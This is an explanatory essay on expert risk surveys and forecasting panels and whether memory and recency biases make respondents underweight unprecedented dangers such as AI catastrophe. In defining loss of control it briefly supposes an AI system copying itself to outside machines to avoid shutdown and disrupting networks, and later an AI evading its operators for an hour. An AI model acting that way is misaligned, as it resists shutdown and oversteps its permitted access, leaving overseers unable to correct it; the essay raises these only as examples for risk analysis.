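# Expert risk surveys and threats without precedent: the case of AI catastrophe

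## What risk surveys ask and what their answers mean

In an expert risk survey, people with relevant knowledge judge how likely various dangers are, how much harm they would do, or both. Governments, insurers and international bodies use such surveys to decide which dangers deserve money and attention. Anyone can compare answers about floods or road accidents with decades of records, but answers about a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) rest on judgement because none has happened. A common worry is that respondents give too little weight to such a danger because no recent event brings it to mind.

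Expert judgements of AI risk can seem far apart, as in two surveys from the second half of 2025. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), leaders and experts from business, academia, government and civil society ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 global risks by severity over the next two years, and 5th over the next ten. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists. On average, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths, within five years if nobody adds new safeguards.

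The Forum's respondents and the AI specialists answered different questions, about differently defined harms, over different periods, and only the specialists gave probabilities. These figures alone therefore don't show that the Forum's respondents overlooked a grave danger or that the specialists exaggerated one.

### Rankings, elicitations and forecasting panels

The World Economic Forum's survey ranks risks as respondents perceive them. Respondents rate risks or choose among them, but are not asked for probabilities. For one question, each respondent picked the risk most likely to present a material global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counted the picks. For another, respondents rated the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings.

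Such a ranking shows which concerns lead within a group at a given moment and, if the organisers repeat it, how the order shifts. It does not measure how large any of the risks is. The World Economic Forum reports that AI came 8th in the count for 2026 with 4% of the picks, a figure that could easily be mistaken for a probability. Suppose every respondent had thought that a trade and sanctions conflict had a 35% chance of causing a global crisis that year and AI a 30% chance. All of them would have picked the trade conflict, and AI would have received no picks. A place in the severity ranking is just as hard to convert into a probability, since it depends on the marks of 32 other risks. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum, writes in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions".

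Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists when data are scarce. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan demonstrates it by asking a colleague how long his drive to the airport could take. The colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. He then puts the minimum at 25 to 30 minutes and gives probabilities for times in between, such as 0.98 for a drive of less than an hour. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin with a single figure tend to stay too close to it.

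Much of the improvement in this example comes from the follow-up question, which reminds the colleague of a forgotten case. When an event has never happened, there are no past cases to recall, so the interviewer must ask about causes and mechanisms instead.

The interviewer obtains a subjective probability, which states how likely one person believes an event to be, given all the evidence that person has. Morgan points out that such beliefs must obey the laws of probability and should converge on the observed frequency where there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Because a catastrophe without precedent has no observed frequency, they describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

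An elicitation can show how likely specialists think a defined harm is and how widely they disagree. It does not usually show what a whole profession thinks, because its organisers, on Morgan's advice, choose experts to cover the main schools of thought rather than to form a representative sample. Morgan also cautions that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it, particularly where individual and social behaviour decides the outcome. A computer scientist, for example, may have no special insight into whether a terrorist group will try to use an AI system to make a weapon, since that depends partly on how terrorists behave.

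A forecasting panel is a group of people who give probabilities for precisely defined events, which the organisers score as the outcomes become known. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes more than 330 experts on AI, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their strong record on past forecasting questions. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

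The main advantage of a panel is that outsiders can check its record. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject specialists about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered long-term risks to humanity, but forecasts about the distant future can't be scored for decades. A panel can therefore give a probability of catastrophe and a record on nearer, more ordinary questions, but we can only assume that accuracy on those questions carries over to catastrophe, because the scores do not test this.

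### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Likelihood is the probability that a defined event happens within a stated period. The period matters: a danger with a 0.1% chance of striking in any one year has roughly a 1% chance of striking at least once in ten. Severity is the amount of harm if the event does happen, in deaths, money or some other unit. Expected harm combines the two. If an event can turn out in several ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and harms h₁, h₂ and so on, then

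expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to set priorities by likelihood-weighted impact. For an event with a single possible outcome, this is likelihood times severity.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a heatwave has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people next year and an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million. The expected harm is 900 deaths for the heatwave and 100,000 for the pandemic. A respondent who believes these figures should name the heatwave when asked for the most likely crisis, and the pandemic when asked for the one with the largest expected harm. A low place on a list of likely crises therefore does not by itself show that respondents have neglected a rare catastrophe.

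The Forum's severity question is harder to interpret. Respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over a period. They could rate how bad the event would be if it occurred, which puts the pandemic far ahead, or they could discount that harm by the chance of its occurring within the period. AI's rise from 30th over two years to 5th over ten fits the second reading, but it also fits a belief that AI systems will become more dangerous as they improve. The World Economic Forum explains the low two-year rank differently, suggesting that respondents saw the danger as distant or counted it under other headings, such as armed conflict or disinformation.

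A rough probability is enough to compare the expected harm of the two threats in the example, since the pandemic would still rank above the heatwave if its estimated probability were a hundred times too high. But words may be too rough even for this. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on verbal expressions of probability. The lowest probability that they would still call "likely" varied among them by a factor of ten thousand. A survey organiser who collects only phrases such as "unlikely but severe" could not tell which of the two threats a respondent considers worse.

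Expected harm is the same for one disaster with 100,000 deaths as for a hundred disasters with 1,000 deaths each. A government may reasonably care more about the single disaster, for instance because it could overwhelm hospitals. That extra weight is a value judgment, and the government should state it openly rather than raise its probability estimate to reflect it.

### Two ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe

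AI misuse is harm that people deliberately cause using AI. For example, a criminal group might use an AI system to write malware and shut down a hospital network with it. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, when those people cannot readily stop them. For example, a system that manages a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines when staff try to switch it off, then disrupt other networks.

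The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for a survey because estimating each risk requires different knowledge. The risk of misuse depends on how many people want to do harm, what AI adds to their abilities, and how well defences work. The risk of loss of control depends more on how AI systems behave when their operators are not watching, and on whether the operators could regain control.

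Survey categories often cut across this distinction. The World Economic Forum gave its respondents a definition that covers "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It sets no minimum level of harm, so it includes both job losses and a weapons disaster. Saeri and colleagues drew finer distinctions, including a category for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. But their category of "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misaligned systems (systems that pursue goals other than those their makers intended) and accidents. Two specialists could give that category the same percentage even if one feared only terrorists and the other only runaway systems.

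### What it means to have no track record

A base rate is how often events of a given class have happened in the past. If a river has flooded a town in 5 of the last 50 years, the base rate is 10% a year. The base rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used for comparison with the new one. Suppose the town built a dam 20 years ago and has flooded only once since. The base rate for the years with the dam is 5%, and someone has to decide which rate is the better guide to next year.

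People who say that a danger has no track record sometimes mean that it has not happened lately. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraph networks in Europe and North America. No one alive remembers it, but records exist, and an expert who looks far enough back can put the storm in a reference class and estimate at least a rough rate.

In other cases the danger is familiar but has never happened at the scale in question. Criminals attack computer networks constantly, but no cyberattack has killed a million people. The smaller attacks are still evidence, but to use them an expert must judge how quickly attacks become rarer as they become worse. Most catastrophic AI misuse is this kind of danger, since the motives and many of the methods are old.

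Finally, a danger may be unprecedented in the sense that no past event shares its essential mechanism. Catastrophic loss of control comes closest to this, though experts could disagree about what counts as a precedent. If an AI system evaded its operators for an hour and did little damage, one expert might see a small instance of the same danger, while another might consider the episode different in kind from a catastrophe because the operators regained control so quickly.

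An unprecedented threat is a harm of a kind or scale that has never occurred. This excludes the solar storm, however unfamiliar it may be. The lack of precedent visibly affects survey answers. Saeri and colleagues observe that precedents can partly anchor estimates for cybercrime and some other areas. They found more disagreement over misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which lack historical base rates.

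### What would count as underweighting

An estimate underweights a threat if it is lower than the evidence available at the time supports. This demanding standard differs from hindsight, which people often use in its place. A catastrophe would not prove that a low estimate of it had been unreasonable, just as a person who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six has made no mistake when a six comes up.

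The other is to compare the answers with a different group's. If generalists give a lower figure than AI specialists, at least one group is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why their panel's figures might be too high. Specialists who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their peers, and those on this panel rated only the risks in their own areas, where their concern may be greatest. Earlier research on long-range forecasts also found that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

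Forecasts of ordinary events can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability should happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and a unique catastrophe provides only one.

Suppose that one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10% and another at 0.1%, and that an observer initially finds the two equally credible. The first expert therefore gives a 90% chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99.9%. If those years pass without one, Bayes' rule implies that the observer's confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Although the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the five years provide little evidence about which is better. A catastrophe would be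 strong evidence for the higher estimate, but by then it would be of little use to know which expert was right.

Evidence of underweighting must therefore be indirect. Some can come from inconsistent estimates. Suppose an expert gives AI catastrophe of any kind a lower probability than a pandemic made with the help of AI, and that pandemic would itself count as an AI catastrophe. These estimates contradict each other, so at least one must change. Other evidence can come from what causes experts to change their estimates. Morgan lists availability, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, among the hazards of elicitation. If experts raise their estimates after a vivid news story that told them nothing new, or lower them merely because years have passed since the last disaster, something other than the evidence is affecting their answers.

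## Availability and recency: does a missing memory lower an estimate?

The worry that surveys give too little weight to unprecedented threats rests on four claims:

- People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind.
- An unprecedented event offers no examples.
- Experts judge in this way too.
- Surveys do not correct for it.

If all four hold, and nothing else replaces the missing examples, survey estimates for such events will be lower than the evidence supports. That last condition is easy to overlook, and much of the evidence against the argument concerns it.

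### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Availability is often a sensible shortcut, since people generally recall common events more easily than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in *Availability* (1973) with recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had the names of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 more famous names and 8.4 of the other 20. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

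In a better-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants judged first place more common for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that words beginning with K come to mind more readily than words with K in third place, such as "ask". But in the word count they used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five test letters came from those eight. Someone who had noticed that consonants tend to come first could have made the same mistakes without trying to recall any words. The experiment with names is less open to this objection, because the famous people were men in half the lists and women in the other half.

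Both experiments used things that participants had encountered and that could be counted. Tversky and Kahneman discuss events without such a count only at the end of their paper, and they rely there on reasoning and everyday examples, not experiments. They suggest that when an event seems too unusual for the past to be a guide, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. People then consider the event very unlikely or impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if one story is especially compelling. On this account, people can give a high estimate to an event that nobody remembers if they find it easy to imagine.

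In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested how imagining an illness affects people's estimates of their chance of catching it. They made up the illness, so none of the participants could remember a case. Some participants imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others imagined symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with people who had only read the description, the first group thought they were more likely to catch the illness and the second group thought they were less likely to.

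Ease of imagining may also affect estimates of AI misuse and loss of control differently. Most people can picture criminals using an AI system to break into a hospital network, because they have read about such break-ins. Loss of control may be harder to picture, or easy to picture only as films have shown it. Tversky and Kahneman argue that producing one compelling scenario makes it harder for people to think of others. A respondent who thinks of a robot uprising and finds it absurd might therefore give a low estimate without considering less dramatic ways operators could lose control.

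### Rare causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated rare causes of death. If a shortage of remembered cases generally lowered estimates, they should have underestimated them. The researchers asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper, how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a reference point, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous answers.

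| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, motor accident group | Average estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The motor accident group tended to overestimate deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and to underestimate deaths from more common ones. Its average estimate for smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, was 88 deaths, which suggests that the lack of a recent case need not produce a low estimate. But smallpox was a notorious killer in the past, so it is not an unprecedented threat. Respondents may also have inferred from its inclusion in a list of causes of death that it still kills people.

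Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people may recall roughly as many cases of a rare cause as of a common one, so their estimates bunch together. People may instead have a roughly accurate but blurred sense of how often things happen. Blurred estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the range, which makes rare causes look too common and common causes too rare. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested both ideas and two others against people's judgements about which of two risks is more frequent. Counting remembered cases among family, friends and acquaintances predicted the answers about as well as blurred knowledge did, and both did better than the other two.

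If blurred knowledge explains why people overestimate rare causes, vivid memories need not play a part. Estimates of AI risk could drift towards the middle in the same way. If the evidence supports a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, this drift would make the average estimate too high, even though nobody remembers such an event. If the evidence supports a 60% chance, the drift would make the average estimate too low, and an observer could easily blame the lack of precedent.

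Lichtenstein and colleagues also noticed that, among causes with similar death tolls, people tended to give dramatic ones such as tornadoes and homicide higher estimates than quiet ones such as asthma and diabetes. Newspaper coverage had a similar slant. In a local paper they examined for 184 days, homicide was reported 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide kills 23% fewer people. Many later writers concluded that news coverage distorts people's estimates.

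The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found two replications, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. In the original data and both replications, the media gave dramatic causes more prominence than their death tolls warranted. People's estimates showed a reliable bias towards dramatic causes only in the original data, and the combined evidence from all three studies favoured no bias. Pachur acknowledges that his method, comparing rank orders, can miss finer distortions. His further analyses suggest that people rely on cases in their own social circle rather than those in the media.

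This finding suggests that a burst of frightening news about AI may raise risk estimates less than critics of the media assume. But if people trust cases from their own circle most, news also cannot fully make up for the fact that nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe. The studies can't show how people judge a danger that could not have affected anyone they know.

### Fifty years without a case

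Suppose that a danger has a 1% chance of striking a given town each year, independently of earlier years. The chance that a resident sees no case in 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. Of 1,000 such towns, we should expect about 605 with no case, 306 with one and 89 with two or more. If one observer in each town reports the local record as the yearly risk, 605 will say zero, 306 will say 2% and the rest will say 4% or more. The average of all 1,000 answers should be close to the correct 1%, but the typical answer is zero. A survey organiser who reports the median would conclude that the danger doesn't exist.

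A worldwide catastrophe is a harder case because all observers share the same history. The chance of 50 years without one is about 60% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 95% if it is 0.1%. After 50 such years, all 1,000 observers would report zero, and adding respondents would not change the average, because they would all rely on the same record. Fifty quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.1% rather than 1%, and it is a mistake to treat them as proof that the risk is close to zero.

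In laboratory experiments, people who learn the odds from their own samples often give rare events too little weight. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups choosing between gambles. One group read the probabilities. The other learned about them by drawing outcomes on a computer for as long as they liked, and typically stopped after about 15 draws. In one problem the options were 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points, which is worth slightly more on average. The gamble was chosen by 48% of the people who read the odds and 20% of those who sampled. Many samplers had seen the large prize less often than its true frequency, or not at all.

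Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. It supports the idea that people who rely on experience give rare events too little weight in their choices. It does not show that survey respondents do the same, because they have no sample of catastrophes to draw on and nobody has told them the odds. An expert who considers how an AI system might evade its operators learns about the danger from descriptions and arguments, but has to estimate the probability themselves.

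People may also give a danger too much weight soon after it strikes and too little once the memory fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back over roughly nine years. The danger itself had probably not changed so quickly. The number of policies also rose, by about a third as much, in nearby communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. Television coverage therefore seems to partly substitute for experience, at least when it concerns a familiar danger close to home.

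### What can raise an estimate without a precedent

People can give a danger extra weight simply because someone has described it. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and taking a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 pounds either way, but 83% preferred the certain loss. According to prospect theory, people faced with a choice treat a small stated probability as though it were larger. In a later version of the theory, from 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed the following weight for a probability p:

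w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses they estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%.

This weight describes how people act on a probability, so someone who pays for insurance as if a 1% risk were 4% may still answer "1%" when asked how likely it is. Overweighting could therefore move AI up a list of priorities without changing anyone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that people sometimes ignore a very small probability instead of exaggerating it, so the direction of the effect is uncertain for the rarest threats.

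Some dangers also alarm people for reasons unrelated to how often they kill. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities. Two factors accounted for most of the differences: "dread", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and "unknown", which covers those that seem new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

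Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979) that these students and League members also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They still ranked it as the riskiest, evidently not because they remembered many victims but probably because a possible disaster mattered more to them. The experts' rankings followed estimates of annual deaths more closely. An expert who judges risk by annual deaths has none to count for an AI catastrophe and might rank it low for that reason, without any failure of memory.

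AI catastrophe has several of the qualities that Slovic describes. Loss of control, in particular, is new, hard to observe in its early stages and uncontrollable by definition. We might therefore expect people to rank AI catastrophe higher than their own probability estimates would justify. If dread has this effect, it was not strong enough to lift AI above 30th of 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's two-year severity ranking. But the Forum's category was so broad that the low rank is weak evidence of how respondents would have placed a catastrophe.

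### Whether expertise helps

Well-informed people know more about risks but can share everyone else's biases. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered among the best-informed citizens in the community. The League members correctly picked the more common cause 76.8% of the time and the students 71.3%. But when the researchers measured how far each pair's judged ratio departed from the general trend, the two groups' departures had a correlation of 0.90, so they were mostly wrong about the same pairs and in the same direction.

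League members are not specialists in mortality, so studies of experts in their own field are more relevant. The economist and physician Dan Ly examined 7,370 emergency doctors in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (2021). On average, they tested 9% of patients with shortness of breath for a blood clot in the lung. A doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points in the ten days after one of their patients turned out to have such a clot, then returned to normal. One patient's clot is almost no evidence that the next patient has one, so recency is a plausible explanation. The effect was small, however, and the study measured tests rather than stated probabilities.

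Experts can also neglect causes they aren't shown. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people how often each of several problems keeps a car from starting. Participants who saw a full list assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a list without three of the main causes. They should have assigned 46.8% to the "other" category to account for the missing causes, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced car mechanics also adjusted far too little for the missing causes. This is perhaps the best evidence that people give a danger less weight when they don't have it in mind, even if they understand it well.

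It also shows that a survey organiser can reduce the problem. A respondent asked an open question about the greatest dangers of the next decade may forget AI, but will at least consider it if it is on a list. Listing AI prevents the kind of omission seen in *Fault Trees*, though it doesn't guarantee a sound estimate, and the number and wording of the categories also affect the answers.

Warnings seem to help less. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed participants 19 pairs of causes that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with those students' answers, and asked them to do better. They gave 29 people an explanation, with worked examples, of how publicity, memory and imagination mislead, and gave 27 others none. On average, 53.8% of answers improved on the earlier ones among people who got the explanation, compared with 52.4% among those who didn't. So telling an expert panel to beware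 of vivid news is unlikely to be enough.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) lists availability among four standard biases and points out that merely asking for a number does not produce accurate probabilities. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy in which an analyst models an expert's errors on past questions with known answers and then adjusts the new estimates. This is impossible without such past estimates, as the paper notes, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

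Both works describe availability as a bias that raises estimates for events that experts remember. This is not quite the same as lowering estimates for events without precedent, but it can have the same effect in a ranking. For example, if a war breaks out, respondents may exaggerate the chance of another one. When each respondent can name only one risk, as in the Forum's count, some may then pick war instead of AI, even if every respondent's estimate for AI is unchanged and correct. How much real rankings move after such events is an empirical question.

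### The case that societies neglect catastrophes

In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from research on floods that experience of small disasters can make people complacent about large ones. Dams and levees prevent the frequent minor floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. A rare flood that overwhelms the defences then does more damage than before. People treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, rather than seeing small floods as a warning of larger ones. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates that makes the same point, describing flood-plain residents as "prisoners of their experience".

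The flood research applies better to AI misuse than to most other unprecedented threats. Companies have dealt with many cyberattacks and have usually recovered, so a security expert might assume that no future attack will be worse than the worst so far. But the research is mostly about how residents and managers behave, and some people don't prepare because they cannot afford insurance or expect the government to pay for the damage. A homeowner who has never thought about a record flood might still give a reasonable estimate if a survey asked about one directly.

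Yudkowsky's essay gives good reasons to expect errors about catastrophic risk, but not all of them suggest that people underestimate it. Yudkowsky also points out that people sometimes judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler claim that the story includes, although each added detail can only make it less probable. For example, they might give a higher probability to a pandemic caused by a virus that terrorists designed with AI than to a pandemic from any cause. A survey that presents AI threats as detailed scenarios could therefore produce estimates that are too high.

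The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), gives three reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. People have no recent experience to bring the danger to mind. They become numb to very large numbers of victims, so their concern does not grow in proportion to the deaths. And the threat of punishment or lawsuits deters recklessness poorly when a catastrophe might destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it. Only the first reason concerns estimates of likelihood. Numbness would distort judgements of severity, and weak deterrence could lead to neglect even if everyone's estimates were accurate.

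Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about familiar and frightening risks. If he is right, a missing memory affects experts less than other people, perhaps because experts learn about dangers from theory and models. That would weaken the claim that experts also judge risks by what they can remember. But experts might also worry more because people who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to make a career of studying it.

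Societies sometimes act against dangers that nobody alive has experienced. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, although none that large has struck in recorded history. Supporters of the availability argument can answer that astronomers had watched a comet collide with Jupiter four years earlier, which gave people something to picture. But if an event on another planet can stand in for a memory, the lack of a precedent on Earth is not decisive. Dramatic tests of AI systems, or incidents that do limited damage, could have a similar effect on estimates of the risk of losing control of AI.

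### What each explanation predicts

Survey respondents might give a low estimate for AI catastrophe for several reasons, including that they have correctly judged the risk to be low. To tell these reasons apart, survey organisers need to compare groups of respondents, versions of a question or answers over time.

| Explanation | What survey answers should show |
|---|---|
| A missing memory lowers estimates | Threats without a precedent get lower probabilities than threats with one, even when the evidence for both is equally strong. |
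| Recency | Estimates jump after an incident by more than it warrants, then sink as time passes, even if no new evidence appears. |
| Ease of imagining | An easily pictured scenario raises estimates and an obscure one lowers them, although neither contains new information. |
| Blurred judgement | Small probabilities come out too high and large ones too low, with or without a precedent. |
| Dread and novelty | AI ranks higher on general ratings of risk than the same respondents' estimates of its probability and death toll would imply. |
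| Sound judgement | Estimates respond to relevant evidence, such as results from safety tests, but not to publicity or irrelevant changes in wording. |

If estimates rise after an AI system escapes its operators' control for an hour, recency may be the cause, but the incident could also be evidence that such systems are harder to contain than experts had believed. A later decline is more informative. If estimates return to their old level within a year, although nobody has improved the safeguards or found any other reason for reassurance, fading memory becomes the more likely explanation.

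Forecasting panels could test the effect of a missing memory more directly, because minor events happen for the first time every year. An organiser could ask about many of these, such as the first cyberattack to shut down a particular kind of factory, along with familiar events that experts consider equally likely. If, among events given a 10% probability, the familiar ones happened about 10% of the time and the first-time ones 20%, that would be good evidence that forecasters underestimate the probability of events without a precedent. If both happened about 10% of the time, the missing memory probably did little harm, at least for minor events.

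## Rankings of perceived risk and how they move with events

Rankings repeated every year or two offer a rougher test of the same idea. If memory drives the answers, a danger should rise in the rankings when it strikes and fall as people forget it, while a danger that has never struck should stay near the bottom. For infectious disease, rankings can be compared before and after covid-19. AI is harder to explain by memory, because it has risen in several rankings without a catastrophe for anyone to remember.

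### Five surveys and their methods

The World Economic Forum draws its respondents from its own network. It received 1,564 responses in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. Of these respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. Everyone's answers count equally, regardless of their expertise in a particular risk.

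For the first edition of its *Global Risk Report*, in 2024, the United Nations (2024) collected more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports, cut the list to 28, and surveyed over 1,100 people in 136 countries. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of each risk, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also said when they expected each risk to have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. The second edition came out on 15 September 2026. Its roughly 1,300 respondents answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

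The French insurer AXA runs a risk survey with the polling firm Ipsos, whose *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) summarises the 13th edition. The *Allianz Risk Barometer*, from the German insurer Allianz, surveys more than 3,000 people who deal with risk in business. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, runs the *Preventive Priorities Survey* on possible conflicts.

| Survey | Who answers | What they judge | Period | Basis of the ranking |
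|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Leaders and experts in the Forum's network | Severity of 33 global risks, from 1 to 7 | Two years and ten years | Average mark |
| United Nations | People in government, business, academia and civil society | Likelihood and severity of 28 global risks | Separate question about timing | Score that combines likelihood and severity |
| AXA | Risk experts and, separately, the public | Their top five emerging risks | Five to ten years | Respondents' choices |
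| Allianz | Risk managers, brokers, insurers and executives | Up to three main risks to companies | Coming year | Share of respondents who name the risk |
| Council on Foreign Relations | American foreign-policy specialists | Likelihood of about 30 possible conflicts and their effect on US interests | Coming year | Three tiers of priority |

Only the UN and the Council ask about both likelihood and severity. The insurers' surveys and the Forum's severity question don't show how respondents weighed one against the other. The surveys also cover harm to different groups. For Allianz's respondents, an AI system that exposes its owner to lawsuits is a serious risk even if it could never injure anyone. The Council's list concentrates on wars and political crises, so it is of little help with pandemics, and AI is likely to appear there mainly as a weapon or a tool for cyberattacks.

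The Forum, the UN and both insurers show respondents a list that includes AI, so if AI ranks low, it can't be because respondents forgot about it.

### Infectious disease before and after covid-19

The Forum has asked about infectious disease for many years, and its place has changed dramatically.

| Forum report | Place of infectious diseases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 2nd | Impact, ten years |
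| January 2020 | 10th | Impact, ten years |
| January 2021 | 1st | Impact, ten years |
| January 2022 | 6th | Severity, ten years |
| January 2025 | 27th | Severity, two years |
| January 2026 | 27th | Severity, two years |
| January 2026 | 22nd | Severity, ten years |

Respondents answered the survey for the 2015 report during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In the following years, infectious diseases dropped out of the top five risks for impact. Respondents answered the survey for the 2020 report in autumn 2019, just before covid-19 appeared, and infectious diseases did not make that report's top ten for likelihood. A year later, they ranked fourth for likelihood and first for impact.

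Until 2021 respondents rated likelihood and impact separately, and the Forum later replaced these ratings with a single question about severity. The apparent 21-place fall of infectious disease between 2021 and 2026 is therefore inexact, but the change in wording alone can't explain a move from the top of one ten-year list to the lower half of another.

The boundaries between categories can also affect how a risk ranks. The World Economic Forum has a separate entry for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards, which includes laboratory leaks and the deliberate release of a disease. A respondent who fears an engineered pandemic could reasonably give "infectious diseases" a low mark and this entry a high one. Few seem to have done so, since the entry ranked 28th in the two-year outlook and 20th in the ten-year outlook.

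The insurers' rankings followed a similar course. AXA's experts ranked climate change first in 11 of the 12 editions before 2026, and pandemics first in the other, in 2020. By 2026 pandemics had dropped out of their top ten. In the *Allianz Risk Barometer*, pandemics rose from 17th in January 2020 to 2nd a year later, then fell to 4th in 2022 and out of the top ten in 2023.

In the UN's 2024 survey, biorisks ranked 11th for importance and a new pandemic 12th. By 2026 they had fallen to 19th and 20th, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). The United Nations reports that these two risks fell more in perceived importance than any other, and that "attention has shifted" since covid-19. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) notes that pandemics and biological threats were in the top ten in three regions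 in 2024 but in none by 2026.

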